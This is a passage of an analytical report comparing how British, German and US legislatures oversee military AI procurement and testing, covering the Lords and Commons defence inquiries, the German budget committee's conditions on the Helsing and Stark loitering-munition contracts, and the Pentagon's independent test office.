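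A general election in July 2024 then interrupted the work. Of the Defence Committee's eleven members when it reported, only Lewell-Buck, Jesse Norman and Derek Twigg had attended the first evidence session. The committee's staff and its specialist adviser, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, helped the new committee continue the inquiry. Without them, the new members would have had to start almost from nothing, as Hungarian ministers did after each change of government.

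### What the Lords asked for and what they got

*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) answers about three dozen conclusions and recommendations. It rarely rejects any outright, so the last column of this table is a matter of judgement.

| What the Lords wanted | What the government replied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Working definitions of fully and partly autonomous weapons | It did not intend to adopt any | Refused |
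| Yearly figures for spending on defence AI | It favoured openness, but AI costs were hard to separate from larger programmes | Deflected |
| Proof that legal reviews of AI weapons work, with thresholds for a new review | A new review would be appropriate after "material changes" | Deflected |
| Enough time and information for Parliament to scrutinise policy | It would share suitable information through appropriate channels | Accepted in principle |
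| Training that lets operators understand and override a system | Agreed, though operators need to know less than engineers | Accepted |
| Enough qualified staff to question suppliers, perhaps on new pay scales | It promised a lead official for AI skills and would explore recruitment allowances | Partly accepted |
| Publication of the ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes, and a yearly report | It would publish the membership and minutes, and was considering regular reports | Mostly accepted |
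| British leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command | Humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons | Deflected |

The government refused to define autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of them. With Russia fighting in Ukraine, it did not want to invite limits that adversaries would ignore. This is a reasonable diplomatic worry, but the refusal makes domestic oversight harder. A legislator who asks how many partly autonomous weapons Britain has cannot get a useful answer while the term has no official meaning.

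The reply on spending compared the problem to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. The comparison is partly fair, since the software in a drone may not have a separate line in the contract. But the Lords wanted the figures to judge whether the ministry was spending a sensible amount, and a rough estimate with stated assumptions would have helped them. The ministry said it was looking for "medium-term solutions".

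The ministry's vaguest answer was about updates to weapons already in service. International law requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and Britain does this through Article 36 reviews. The Lords asked what would trigger a new review of a weapon that changes its behaviour after it enters service. The ministry replied that reviews were iterative and not a single "review and release" event. It did not say how large a change must be to count as material, or who decides. If the program that identifies armoured vehicles in drone video were retrained, it could behave quite differently in snow without anyone on the project calling the change material.

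On skills, the Lords found that the ministry paid around half of what commercial employers offered, because it had to use ordinary civil service grades. Officials in Warsaw had described almost the same gap to Betz in 2000. The Lords wanted staff who could give suppliers' offers "demanding scrutiny". The government acknowledged the shortage, said it might be unable to compete on pay, and hoped that interesting work and a sense of purpose would attract people. Some specialists accept lower pay for interesting work, but Poland's experience suggests that a ministry should not rely on finding enough of them.

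The most visible concession concerned the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that the ministry set up in 2021. The ministry now publishes the panel's minutes, so outsiders can see how it uses the panel. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, was the first since February. In between, the government published a Strategic Defence Review that put AI at the centre of its plans. Members asked to meet more often, and some called the review's limited coverage of Britain's part in shaping the law and norms for military AI a missed opportunity.

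The panel has a reasonable mix of people. The December meeting included academics, a senior technologist from the arms company BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Their advice was often practical. They wanted operators to have real ways of disagreeing with a machine, and warned against "AI washing", or selling ordinary software as AI. But the minutes of the 90-minute meeting contain no test results, and the panel only advises. In 2024 the ministry was still examining whether independent experts could consider sensitive uses of AI.

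### What the sub-committee could not find out

Lewell-Buck presented the Commons report to the House on 13 January 2025. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative, asked whether the ministry had specialists who were "intellectually equipped" to judge proposals for new weapons. She replied that not all the information the sub-committee wanted had been "readily available", according to the official record (Hansard, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). Members still had no clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI and were not even sure where its Defence AI Centre, the focal point for technical work on AI, was based.

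A committee that cannot find out where an office is located, which is not sensitive information, will struggle to learn how a targeting model performs in fog. The ministry's own knowledge seems to have been patchy, however, so it may not have been hiding much. It could not give a total for its AI spending, and each of the armed services ran its own AI development, which Lewell-Buck said caused confusion and duplication. According to the Defence Sub-Committee's transcript of its final hearing, she had already told the minister that the department had "lots of different bodies, strategies and frameworks" for AI. Where the ministry has not collected information, Parliament would have to make it do so before more hearings could help.

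Ministers also faced no questions in the January debate, because when a select committee makes a statement to the House, other members question the committee and not the government. Helen Maguire, a Liberal Democrat, asked when the government would deal with the ethical issues from the Lords report. Lewell-Buck answered that it was "way above my pay grade" to speak for the government. Cartlidge, who had testified to the inquiry as a minister but was now in opposition, called the report excellent. He urged the committee to monitor the ethical questions too, though mainly so that new definitions of autonomy would not limit the armed forces.

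### Caution and speed

The Commons committee found a "say-do gap" at the ministry, which had good priorities for AI but could not say how it would achieve them. It wanted the ministry to become "AI-native", treating AI as a core part of defence instead of a novelty. Its recommendations included more AI in military education, easier movement of specialists between civilian and defence jobs, faster security clearances and simpler procurement for small firms. It also wanted the ministry to assess whether it had enough computing power, data centres and semiconductors, Computer Weekly reported. The Stack reported the committee's advice on culture under the headline *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*. In the Defence Committee's *MOD must learn from Ukraine and embrace AI* (2025), Lewell-Buck said Britain "must move fast to avoid falling behind".

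Both committees had a good case. The Commons committee could cite Ukraine, where AI already helped drones reach targets despite jamming, and a British procurement system that took 10 to 15 years to procure a ship or an aircraft. The Lords committee could cite the risk that only a model's supplier would be able to inspect its training data. Lewell-Buck did not accept that the two reports conflicted, and told the House that progress should happen within an ethical and accountable framework, with a human in the loop.

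Still, "fail fast" works best when failures are easy to detect. A start-up's engineers find out within minutes that their app has crashed, but if a recognition program labels a tractor as a tank, the operator may believe it, and the strike that follows may destroy the evidence of the error. Failing fast is good advice for a ministry that finds its failures early by counting errors on a test range. The faster the ministry adopts AI, the more it needs such trials. The Commons committee had left reliability out of its inquiry, so it was poorly placed to make that argument.

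The government replied to the committee on 4 April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The Ministry of Defence has since cited that reply for its plans to train staff and develop central guidance on assurance. Its actions over the following year and a half give a better idea of how seriously it took the two committees. It went a long way towards the speed the Commons wanted. In the June 2026 directive *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry's leaders told staff to include AI in all major exercises and give every civil servant suitable AI objectives. The directive includes developing a legal and ethical framework for using AI as one task in a list, four years after the ministry published its ethical principles.

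The ministry also created Taskforce RAID in June 2026 to get AI to the forces quickly. It reports directly to the chief of the defence staff and works in sprints of six to nine months. The Commons inquiry took almost thirteen months from launch to report, and the government's reply took another three. At that pace, a committee could open an inquiry into one of the taskforce's projects and report after the project had ended.

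### The money in the investment plan

*The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) is the clearest public account of what Britain intends to buy. The government unveiled it on 30 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *UK DIP 2026*, Janes, 2026). The ministry will put more than £5 billion of its £298 billion four-year defence budget into autonomous systems, such as drones, uncrewed vessels and pilotless fighter jets.

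Another £1.8 billion will go to the Digital Targeting Web, which connects sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services. The defence secretary told Parliament in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that the web would cut the time from decision to strike. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the concept strong but argues that its success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

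The web is also harder to oversee than a single drone. If one program identifies a vehicle, another ranks it as a target and a third suggests which weapon to use, each may pass its own tests while an early mistake still affects the later steps. Members of the ethics panel warned in December 2025 that AI tools used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. They suggested that future doctrine could cover how to track where AI systems had informed smaller actions and how they had been checked.

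Parliament still lacks the spending figure that the Lords requested. The plan's section on AI lists four items:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which covers software that supports decisions across defence
- £80 million for software that helps army commanders decide
- £20 million for AI that analyses underwater surveillance data

These add up to £300 million, about 0.1 per cent of the four-year total. But Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) puts the plan's funding for military AI at over £5 billion, in addition to £5 billion for drones. Both figures could be defensible, because the ministry writes that its AI investment will be much larger than its spending on specific AI programmes. A legislator judging whether the ministry spends enough on testing would have to choose between totals that differ more than sixteenfold.

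The plan does improve financial oversight. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, the ministry had gone three years without a detailed investment plan. It must now report to Parliament every year, beginning by July 2027, on progress and on changes to its financial plans, so committees will be able to see which projects are late or over budget. The commitment does not require the ministry to report how often a system made mistakes in trials.

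The minister who made the plan's promises may also not be the one who has to answer for the annual update. Dan Jarvis signed the plan's foreword after succeeding John Healey earlier that summer, and Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis by September. In Poland in the 1990s, frequent changes of minister gave officers a reason not to share their planning with civilians. Britain has many more permanent officials, so the damage should be smaller, but few of them are AI specialists.

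The armed forces are also short of expertise. In the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* (2026), Britain's most senior officer, an engineer by background, said he could not pretend to be an expert on the science behind recent AI. He has a monthly tutorial with the ministry's chief scientific adviser. This is a good, inexpensive remedy, and members of the Defence Committee would benefit from similar tutorials with someone who does not work for the ministry.

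### How the ministry checks its own AI

The ministry's main rulebook for AI is JSP 936, a set of directives on "dependable" AI that it published in 2024. JSP 936 turned five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for particular people. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains how this works in practice. Under it, the drone-video program would go through roughly these steps if the army adopted it:

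1. The project team gathers evidence about how the program performs and arranges it into an argument that the army can rely on it. The ministry calls this assurance.
2. The team assesses legal, safety and ethical risks. Someone at the lowest suitable level accepts them, unless the use is novel, risky or contentious, in which case the decision may go up as far as a minister.
3. The army's Responsible AI Senior Officer makes sure that the army has the right processes for all this, and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that others could audit.
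4. The ministry summarises the statements from its organisations in a public report.

Seventeen organisations have such an officer, from the Royal Navy to the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The arrangement is useful because a named person answers for each organisation and written evidence should exist if anyone asks for it. The ministry says these officers are not "developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". Their job is to check that a process exists, so someone else has to check the AI systems themselves.

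That person usually belongs to the organisation that wants to use the program, as did the bodies that reviewed Poland's purchase of Maven. The people closest to a system often find its faults first, so this isn't a reason to distrust every result. But they also have a deadline and a commander waiting. The public report describes no case in which a senior officer for responsible AI stopped or delayed a project.

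Across all the organisations' statements, the report identifies the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Some organisations lack the maturity to act as "intelligent customers", meaning customers who know what they are buying, and contract terms vary too much. The ministry deserves credit for publishing these findings about itself. However, the report does not cover the performance of any particular system, and its tone elsewhere is hard to reconcile with the findings, since the ministry describes itself as a leader in responsible AI while calling its own implementation "formative".

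By the time of the 2026 investment plan, the ministry was promising new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI, a new strategic approach and an AI Expert Advisory Group. Updating the 2022 rules makes sense now that chatbots and agents have arrived, but the armed forces already have the orders and money to speed up while the revised rules are still pending. The sub-committee's complaint about too many bodies still applies, since the ministry has added at least two.

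### The November disclosure and the case for mandatory testing

In November 2026 a freedom of information request showed that the ministry also does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. Thomas (2026) reported that it leaves individual staff to verify information generated by AI.

The disclosure concerns documents, not weapons, and the practice has a sensible defence. No department keeps a central register of who used a spreadsheet, and an official who signs a paper should answer for its contents however it was written. But a chatbot, unlike a spreadsheet, can invent a plausible fact or source. If such an error reaches a policy paper, the minister may repeat it to a committee, and neither will know where it came from. The ministry had also spent the previous five months encouraging its whole staff to use AI.

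A rule less demanding than a central register would help. *Laying the Groundwork* ends with a two-line note that humans wrote it and used AI tools for spell checks and summaries, which people then reviewed. The ministry could add the same note to the end of every policy document.

Critics also want firmer rules for weapons, such as the mandatory testing that Cole and Wilkinson call for. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) names secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards as threats to human control. The ministry usually answers that humans will have "context-appropriate" involvement in any weapon that selects and attacks targets. Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that such assurances were "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

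In its reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence said that a fast air defence system or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. It has not given a minimum that an outsider could check, such as how long an operator must have to reject a target. The ministry also told the Lords that it already tests and evaluates weapons before use, monitors them during use and investigates afterwards. If so, a legal duty to test might change less than its supporters hope. A duty to show the test results to someone independent of the project, including after each update, would change more. British companies' new access to Ukrainian battlefield images makes this duty more pressing.

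### Who could give a second opinion

Parliament's own advisers can explain the technology but cannot examine a system. Payne, who advised the sub-committee, is a respected scholar of strategy, but he was one person working on one inquiry, and measuring error rates is outside his field. Parliament's science office, POST, has produced a briefing on automated weapons, which explains, for example, that defensive systems able to respond to incoming missiles have been in use for over 20 years. Members can use such a briefing to ask better questions, but they cannot use it to check whether the answers are true.

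Members also learn from informal groups. In September 2025 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI) heard from a British colonel, a Royal Air Force group captain and a Polish digital affairs minister, according to APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Such groups have no power to demand documents, so officers can choose what to tell them.

The National Audit Office has much better access to a department's papers. Its defence work is strongest on money. Dods reports that it found a £16.9 billion gap between the cost of the equipment the ministry wanted and the funds available. It could use the same powers to check whether every AI contract gives the state the right to test each update, and whether the evidence behind the yearly assurance statements exists. Auditors would not need to know how to train a neural network to make these checks. No published audit seems to have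 made them yet for a British military AI system, and judging the quality of the tests would require specialists whom the auditors would probably have to hire.

The ministry's chief scientific adviser has some authority when challenging a general, and the government has opened what it calls Europe's largest drone testing site, in Swindon. Ministers therefore have more technical advice than most of their post-communist counterparts had, but the ministry controls both the adviser and the site. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, proposes a market of trusted firms that would assure military AI. These firms could employ specialists the ministry can't recruit at its salaries. They would also depend on the ministry or the suppliers for contracts, so Parliament would need to know who chose and paid them.

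The AI Security Institute looks like the obvious candidate to test defence systems and report on them to Parliament, because the British government set it up to evaluate advanced AI models and it employs people who can do so. It belongs to the science department, which at least separates it from the armed forces. But in its 2024 reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence described a narrow relationship with the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in which the two would work together to understand threats from the most advanced general-purpose models and support wider work on national security. The ministry did not offer the institute a role in testing defence systems or reporting on them to Parliament.

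The institute's experience should be useful for assessing chatbots that summarise intelligence or draft plans, because they resemble the models it already studies. Assessing a small program that runs on a drone would require infrared footage, staff with high security clearances and someone who can recognise a camouflaged howitzer at dusk. The ministry has these, but the institute has distance from the project, so a joint team would make more sense than giving the job to either alone. The team would still be part of the executive, so Parliament would be no better informed unless ministers agreed to share its findings with cleared members of the Defence Committee.

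## Germany: a budget committee that approves each large contract

Germany's defence ministry needs approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it signs any contract worth more than 25 million euros. The committee can therefore block a purchase of military AI, whereas Britain's select committees can criticise the Ministry of Defence's plans for AI but cannot stop it from signing a contract. In February 2026 the German ministry asked to buy AI-guided attack drones from two young companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. The committee agreed, but cut the maximum the ministry could spend on them by more than half.

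The Polish and Hungarian committees of the 1990s had nothing like this power. Still, members who can refuse to fund a drone may be unable to tell whether it works.

### How the 25-million-euro rule works

The finance ministry sends the defence ministry's request to the committee as a paper. The drones were item 11 on the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (agenda) for 25 February. Five members, one from each party group, act as rapporteurs for such papers, studying them for their colleagues. Three of the five belong to opposition parties. The rapporteurs work with their own assistants and the staff of their party groups. The defence committee also discusses the papers, as the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for its July sitting shows, but the budget committee decides.

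The committee's documents are most informative to members about money. In January, press reports put the drone deal at about €600 million. On 10 February, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported that the Financial Times had obtained the documents. They described two initial contracts of €269 million each, with options that could raise the total to €4.3 billion, about seven times the figure in the press.

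The secretariat issued the agenda six days before the vote, with a weekend in between. Since the documents had leaked by 10 February, the rapporteurs probably had at least two weeks to review them. That is enough time to read a contract and question officials, but not to commission a trial.

Committee members can approve a procurement paper, refuse it, postpone it or attach binding conditions. In April 2026 they held up an order for the German brigade in Lithuania because the unit price had doubled and the ministry had not supplied documents on competition, according to longform.social (2026). In June they insisted on competitive bids for fuel containers, according to the defence news service Großwald (*Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements, Including F123 Anti-Submarine Systems*, 2026).

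Rearmament has greatly increased the committee's workload. The defence ministry's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro* counts 40 papers, worth over €26 billion, in 2023 up to the approval of the Arrow air defence system. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) counts 103 papers, worth over €83.5 billion, in 2025. By 7 November 2026 the committee had decided another 68, and the ministry planned 38 more by the end of the year. Sixteen came up in a single July sitting. On another occasion the committee approved thirty projects worth €50 billion together, according to defence-industry.eu's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects*. Five rapporteurs can hardly have examined thirty contracts closely, though they did attach conditions to some.

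The budget committee must still approve each large contract after the procurement reforms of 2025 and 2026. The cabinet raised the limits for simplified purchasing from 1 August 2025, but these limits concern small contracts, according to a Bundestag committee report on the accompanying procurement bill. On 4 November 2026 the budget committee approved six "25-million" papers, worth almost €1.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

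### Two drones and one vote

Both drones are loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they have a target and then dive into it with a warhead. The ministry wanted the brigade in Lithuania to get them first. It had bought both for testing in April 2025, according to Calibre Defence. The figures below come mainly from DroneXL (2026) and Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*.

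| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Catapult | Vertical take-off |
| Initial contract | €269 million | €269 million |
| Planned quantity | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Contract value per drone | About €63,000 | About €122,000 |
| Ceiling in the ministry's proposal | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Ceiling after the vote | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Trials in October 2025 | 17 successful flights out of 17 | No hits in four attempts |

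The value per drone is the contract value divided by the number of drones, so it will overstate the price of a drone if the contracts also cover ground equipment or training.

The trials were too small to show how reliable either drone was, though the results were a good reason to worry more about Virtus. A drone that fails on one flight in ten would still complete 17 flights without a failure about one time in six, and a drone that hits half its targets would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

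They also measured different things, since a flight can succeed without ending in a hit. The HX-2 had a much worse record in combat. Tobias Pflüger, writing for the antimilitarist research group IMI (2026) just before the vote, collected the press reports. Die Welt reported that in one Ukrainian unit about 40% of missions ended in a hit or a near miss, and almost one drone in five crashed on launch or got lost in flight because of jamming or a defect. Bloomberg reported that jamming near the front had cut the link between the drones and their operators. DroneXL mentions a briefing from Kyiv that put the hit rate under Russian jamming at 36%. Helsing denied those claims and told Bloomberg that the early hit rates were encouraging and that it was too soon to draw conclusions from the front.

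Bloomberg's report drew partly on a November 2025 presentation by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, so the military knew about these problems three months before the vote. Members could read about them from January because journalists had found out. It is not publicly known whether the ministry had already told the rapporteurs.

The argument before the vote was largely about Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded Palantir and holds a stake in Stark. Sebastian Schäfer, the Greens' rapporteur, demanded to know who owned the company and suggested that Stark replace him. The ministry sent members a confidential report stating that Thiel had only a passive minority stake and no say in operations. Stark put the stake at less than 10%, without special voting rights. The governing CDU/CSU saw fewer problems than the ministry did, according to Table.Media's *Combat drone procurement*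 (2026).

Pflüger considered the investors behind both companies more important than whether the drones worked. He also complained that hardly anyone still mentioned rules for using such weapons, which had been central when Germany debated armed drones in 2020 and 2021. He noted that a former deputy defence spokesman of the Social Democrats in parliament had become a senior vice president at Stark, and that a Helsing co-founder had once worked in the defence ministry. Pflüger opposes buying such weapons at all, but the career moves matter regardless, because they gave the companies people who knew how the ministry and parliament make decisions, while parliament had no comparable insight into how the companies build their software.

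### The conditions, and what followed

The committee approved both initial contracts and limited each company to €1 billion. In their proposal, members warned of "de facto budget commitments" lasting for years if parliament gave up control, and did not mention Thiel. The limit cut Helsing's possible earnings by about a third and Stark's by almost two thirds, which may have reassured members who were worried about Stark for other reasons.

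Accounts differ on when the ministry must return to the budget committee for approval. According to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026), only orders beyond the ceiling need a new vote. Großwald reports that every further order needs one, which would give the committee far more chances to react to bad results.

The condition that turned out to matter most for the technology is that the ministry may buy the drones in series only after they pass qualification, the tests that show whether a weapon meets its requirements. By November 2026 the ministry had placed firm orders only for the munitions used in those tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The quantities in the table are therefore plans, and most of the money will remain unspent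 until the drones pass.

In April the committee approved a third loitering munition, Rheinmetall's FV-014, Janes reported. Rheinmetall had missed the first round because it had no working demonstrator for the trials. Before the April vote, junge Welt, a left-wing daily, cited a report in Der Spiegel that members had not yet learned the price or the quantity. Reuters had by then quoted a finance ministry paper that put the price at about €300 million, but it is a poor sign if legislators have to get the price from a news agency.

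Virtus passed its tests with live warheads in late August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The tests checked whether the drones reliably hit set targets and whether the warheads worked. The procurement office announced that they were an important part of the drones' qualification, which was still under way. The office expects deliveries and training to begin before the end of 2026, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). The brigade in Lithuania is to have the drones in 2027.

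This was a clear improvement for Virtus, which had missed four times in a row. The improvement also supports the committee's decision to keep Stark in the competition and make the large order depend on later tests. Cancelling the contract in February would have meant judging the drone while it was still changing.

### What a veto over money can test

A lawyer or an accountant could have asked the members' questions about ownership, total cost and delivery, and those questions had useful effects. The qualification condition went further by making a large payment depend on a test. It allowed members who could not judge a guidance system themselves to insist that someone else do so before the money was paid.

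The value of this condition depends on the quality of the test. The test centre at Meppen, in north-west Germany, belongs to the same procurement office that buys the drones. The United States, by contrast, has a testing office outside the programmes it examines. The German procurement office has announced that both drones passed, but not how many it fired, how many missed or what score counted as a pass. Committee members may have received these details in confidence; otherwise, they know only that the office passed the drones it is buying.

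A better condition would not have cost much. For members to be 95% confident that a drone hits at least nine times in ten, the test centre would need 29 hits in 29 shots, because a drone that hits exactly 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of doing that. At €63,000 each, 29 HX-2s would cost about €1.8 million, less than 1% of the initial contract. Testing under jamming, in fog or against decoys would require more shots for each set of conditions. The committee could let engineers choose the conditions and ask for a table of shots and hits.

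Jamming also affects human control, because a drone that has lost its link to the operator can finish its attack only if its software takes over. A committee member who asks how well the drone copes with jamming is therefore also asking what it does when nobody can call it off. Published accounts of the committee's conditions by DroneXL, Großwald and Table.Media mention neither question.

Other members put similar questions to the government in writing, and the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) contains its brief answers. When AfD legislators asked who would be responsible if a software fault led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government replied that it could assess this only case by case. Asked whether the Bundeswehr requires firms such as Helsing to disclose source code, it said that contracts make provision for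 key technologies. It referred three times to an earlier reply that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law, regulations and rules of engagement, which is an assurance about intentions that gives legislators nothing to check.

The government's most substantial answer was that the Bundestag, which has to authorise every armed deployment abroad, sets the framework for each one in the mandate. In principle, members could use a mandate to restrict where a drone may attack without a link to its operator. But the first drones are going to a brigade that Germany is stationing permanently in Lithuania, and a peacetime posting in an allied country does not need such a mandate. Members who want limits before a crisis would have to ask for them in the contract or in the rules for the drone's use. In November 2026 the government again answered that armed unmanned systems are subject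 to the same legal requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This is legally sound, but it does not explain how a commander would establish that a particular model can meet those requirements.

Software updates could further weaken the committee's condition. The contracts contain an "innovation clause" that requires the latest technology. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, explains that development continues under the agreement and that the forces will buy, test and train at the same time. The drones also do not need approval as aircraft, because the law classes them as munitions. Wiegold writes that delivering a product before it is mature is usually a fault, but is intended here. The war in Ukraine is a good argument for this approach, since a drone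 with year-old software may be useless against current jamming. One industry paper, *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung* (Lobbyregister), even proposed contracts with automated product updates.

But the 25-million-euro rule applies only to contracts, so the drone will not come back to the committee if an update that the supplier has already promised arrives after qualification. Members could use their next resolution to require a repeat of the relevant tests, and a short report of the results, whenever the guidance or recognition software changes. The ministry would want an exception for urgent wartime fixes, which could last a few weeks until the tests are finished.

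### Who else could tell the committee

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs an office of technology assessment for the Bundestag. In 2020 the office published a study of autonomous weapons that covered the state of the technology, possible military uses, ethics, the law of war and arms control. The study is good preparation for the questions above because it explains why losing a radio link matters and where the legal arguments lie. It came out before Helsing or Stark existed, so it could not help members choose between their drones. The office could write a short technical note on a type of weapon about a year before a purchase, but six days before a vote would be too late.

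The Federal Court of Audit is better placed to examine a contract. It is independent of the government, and its reports go to the budget committee. Klara Geywitz, the candidate for vice-president of the court, introduced herself to the committee in December 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025) for that sitting. Like Britain's National Audit Office, the court could check whether contracts give the state the right to test each update. It could also compare what the ministry told members with the ministry's files. It does not seem to have published anything on the two drones.

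Any soldier, including those who will use the drones, can write to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces without going through a superior. The commissioner can also visit units and reports to the Bundestag every year. Once the first battery is training, its soldiers will know how often a drone crashes after launch or loses its signal, and some will presumably complain. This form of oversight relies on complaints and has unusually good access to a secret programme, but it will still miss faults that soldiers cannot see.

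### The complaint about speed

In August 2025 the head of the procurement office, Annette Lehnigk-Emden, reopened an old argument about whether the €25 million threshold is too low, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). The CDU's business council lobbies for adjusting it for inflation. In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the CDU chair of the defence committee, proposed abolishing the procurement papers altogether, according to *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026). He wants parliament to be involved earlier, through a body that would oversee planning.

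The complaint is partly justified. Every paper has to pass through two ministries before members see it, and the committee can then decide only on days when it sits. When it held up the April order for the Lithuania brigade, which is meant to be fully equipped in 2027, the next opportunity to release the order was in mid-May. The rule also makes members with sixteen papers to consider spend part of their time on contracts that nobody disputes.

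The committee took up little of the time in the drone purchase, though. The ministry bought the test drones in April 2025, and the committee voted ten months later, about two weeks after the documents leaked. Nine months after the vote, the drones were still going through qualification. The committee did hold back the series order until the tests were complete, but if the ministry had ordered thousands of untested drones, it might have had to modify them all later.

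The ministry also does not seem to be short of approved money. In December 2026 it expected to spend less than its budget for the year, so the government would need to borrow less, according to hartpunkt's *Minderausgaben des Verteidigungsministeriums im laufenden Jahr führen zu geringerer Kreditaufnahme* (2026). Late approvals can also lead to underspending, so the committee may still cause some delay. But it had approved contracts worth over €83.5 billion the year before, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of delay.

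Defenders of the rule add that parliament has already given up other controls. Germany has largely exempted defence spending from its constitutional limit on debt. According to Xpert.Digital, the coalition also moved to suspend regular defence reports to parliament, which Schäfer called "a massive dismantling of parliamentary control". With no firm limit on the total and fewer reports, the vote on each contract becomes more important. A motion in the Bundestag instead called for a compulsory yearly report on procurement and regular evaluation by outsiders.

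Röwekamp is right that parliament should be involved earlier. By the time a contract reaches the budget committee, officers and officials have already decided how often the drone may miss and what it should do without a signal. Members can then do little except limit the money or attach conditions to it. A body that discussed these requirements with the ministry a year before the contract could influence them, but the ministry would have less reason to listen if parliament had given up its power to refuse the contract.

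Raising the threshold is a more modest reform, but it would affect software more than tanks. The average paper in 2025 was worth about €810 million, so most of the spending would still need the committee's approval at a threshold of €50 million or even €100 million. AI programs can cost much less. Britain has set aside £20 million for AI to analyse underwater surveillance data, an amount that would probably fall below even the current German threshold. If the Bundestag raises the threshold to save time, it could keep the old one for software that helps to select or attack targets.

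## United States: independent weapons testing and what Congress learns from it

Germany's procurement office runs the test centre that passed the drones it was buying. The US Congress objected to a similar arrangement in the US armed forces, and in 1983 it created an office inside the Pentagon, but outside the programmes that buy weapons, to oversee operational tests and report the results to the defense secretary and to Congress. The office is known by its head's title, Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.

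Neither the British Parliament nor the Bundestag has anything like the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, which reports to Congress. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts by about three quarters, and in the summer of 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of the office's reports off the public web.

### Why Congress created the office

American soldiers in Vietnam died with jammed M16 rifles in their hands. The military knew about the problems with the rifle and its ammunition but rushed the rifle to troops anyway, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* In 1971 Congress began to require reports on operational tests. The Pentagon then told each service to give this testing to commands independent of a weapon's developers and eventual users, according to the National Academies. Those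 commands still answered to their own service's chief of staff, who often wanted the weapon.

In 1983 Congress passed a law creating an independent weapons testing office, so that it no longer relied on the services to check themselves. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, traces the law to reports of conflicts of interest. The officials who bought weapons also oversaw the operational tests, which were often inadequate, and new systems performed poorly in service. The Senate voted for the new office by 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Three years later Congress added live-fire testing, which shows how well a vehicle and its crew survive being hit, after army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public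 weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### From the test range to the committee

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines the role of the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The director must be a civilian, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A president who dismisses the director must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, may take concerns straight to the defense secretary, and may see any Pentagon record needed for the job. The director must also answer any congressional committee's request for information about operational testing.

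A second provision, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, makes large weapon programmes go through these steps:

1. Plan: the director approves the test plan in writing, including the money for it. The operational test cannot start before that.
2. Test: typical soldiers use the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's employees must stay out of it, except for jobs they would also do in a war. A computer simulation does not count as a test.
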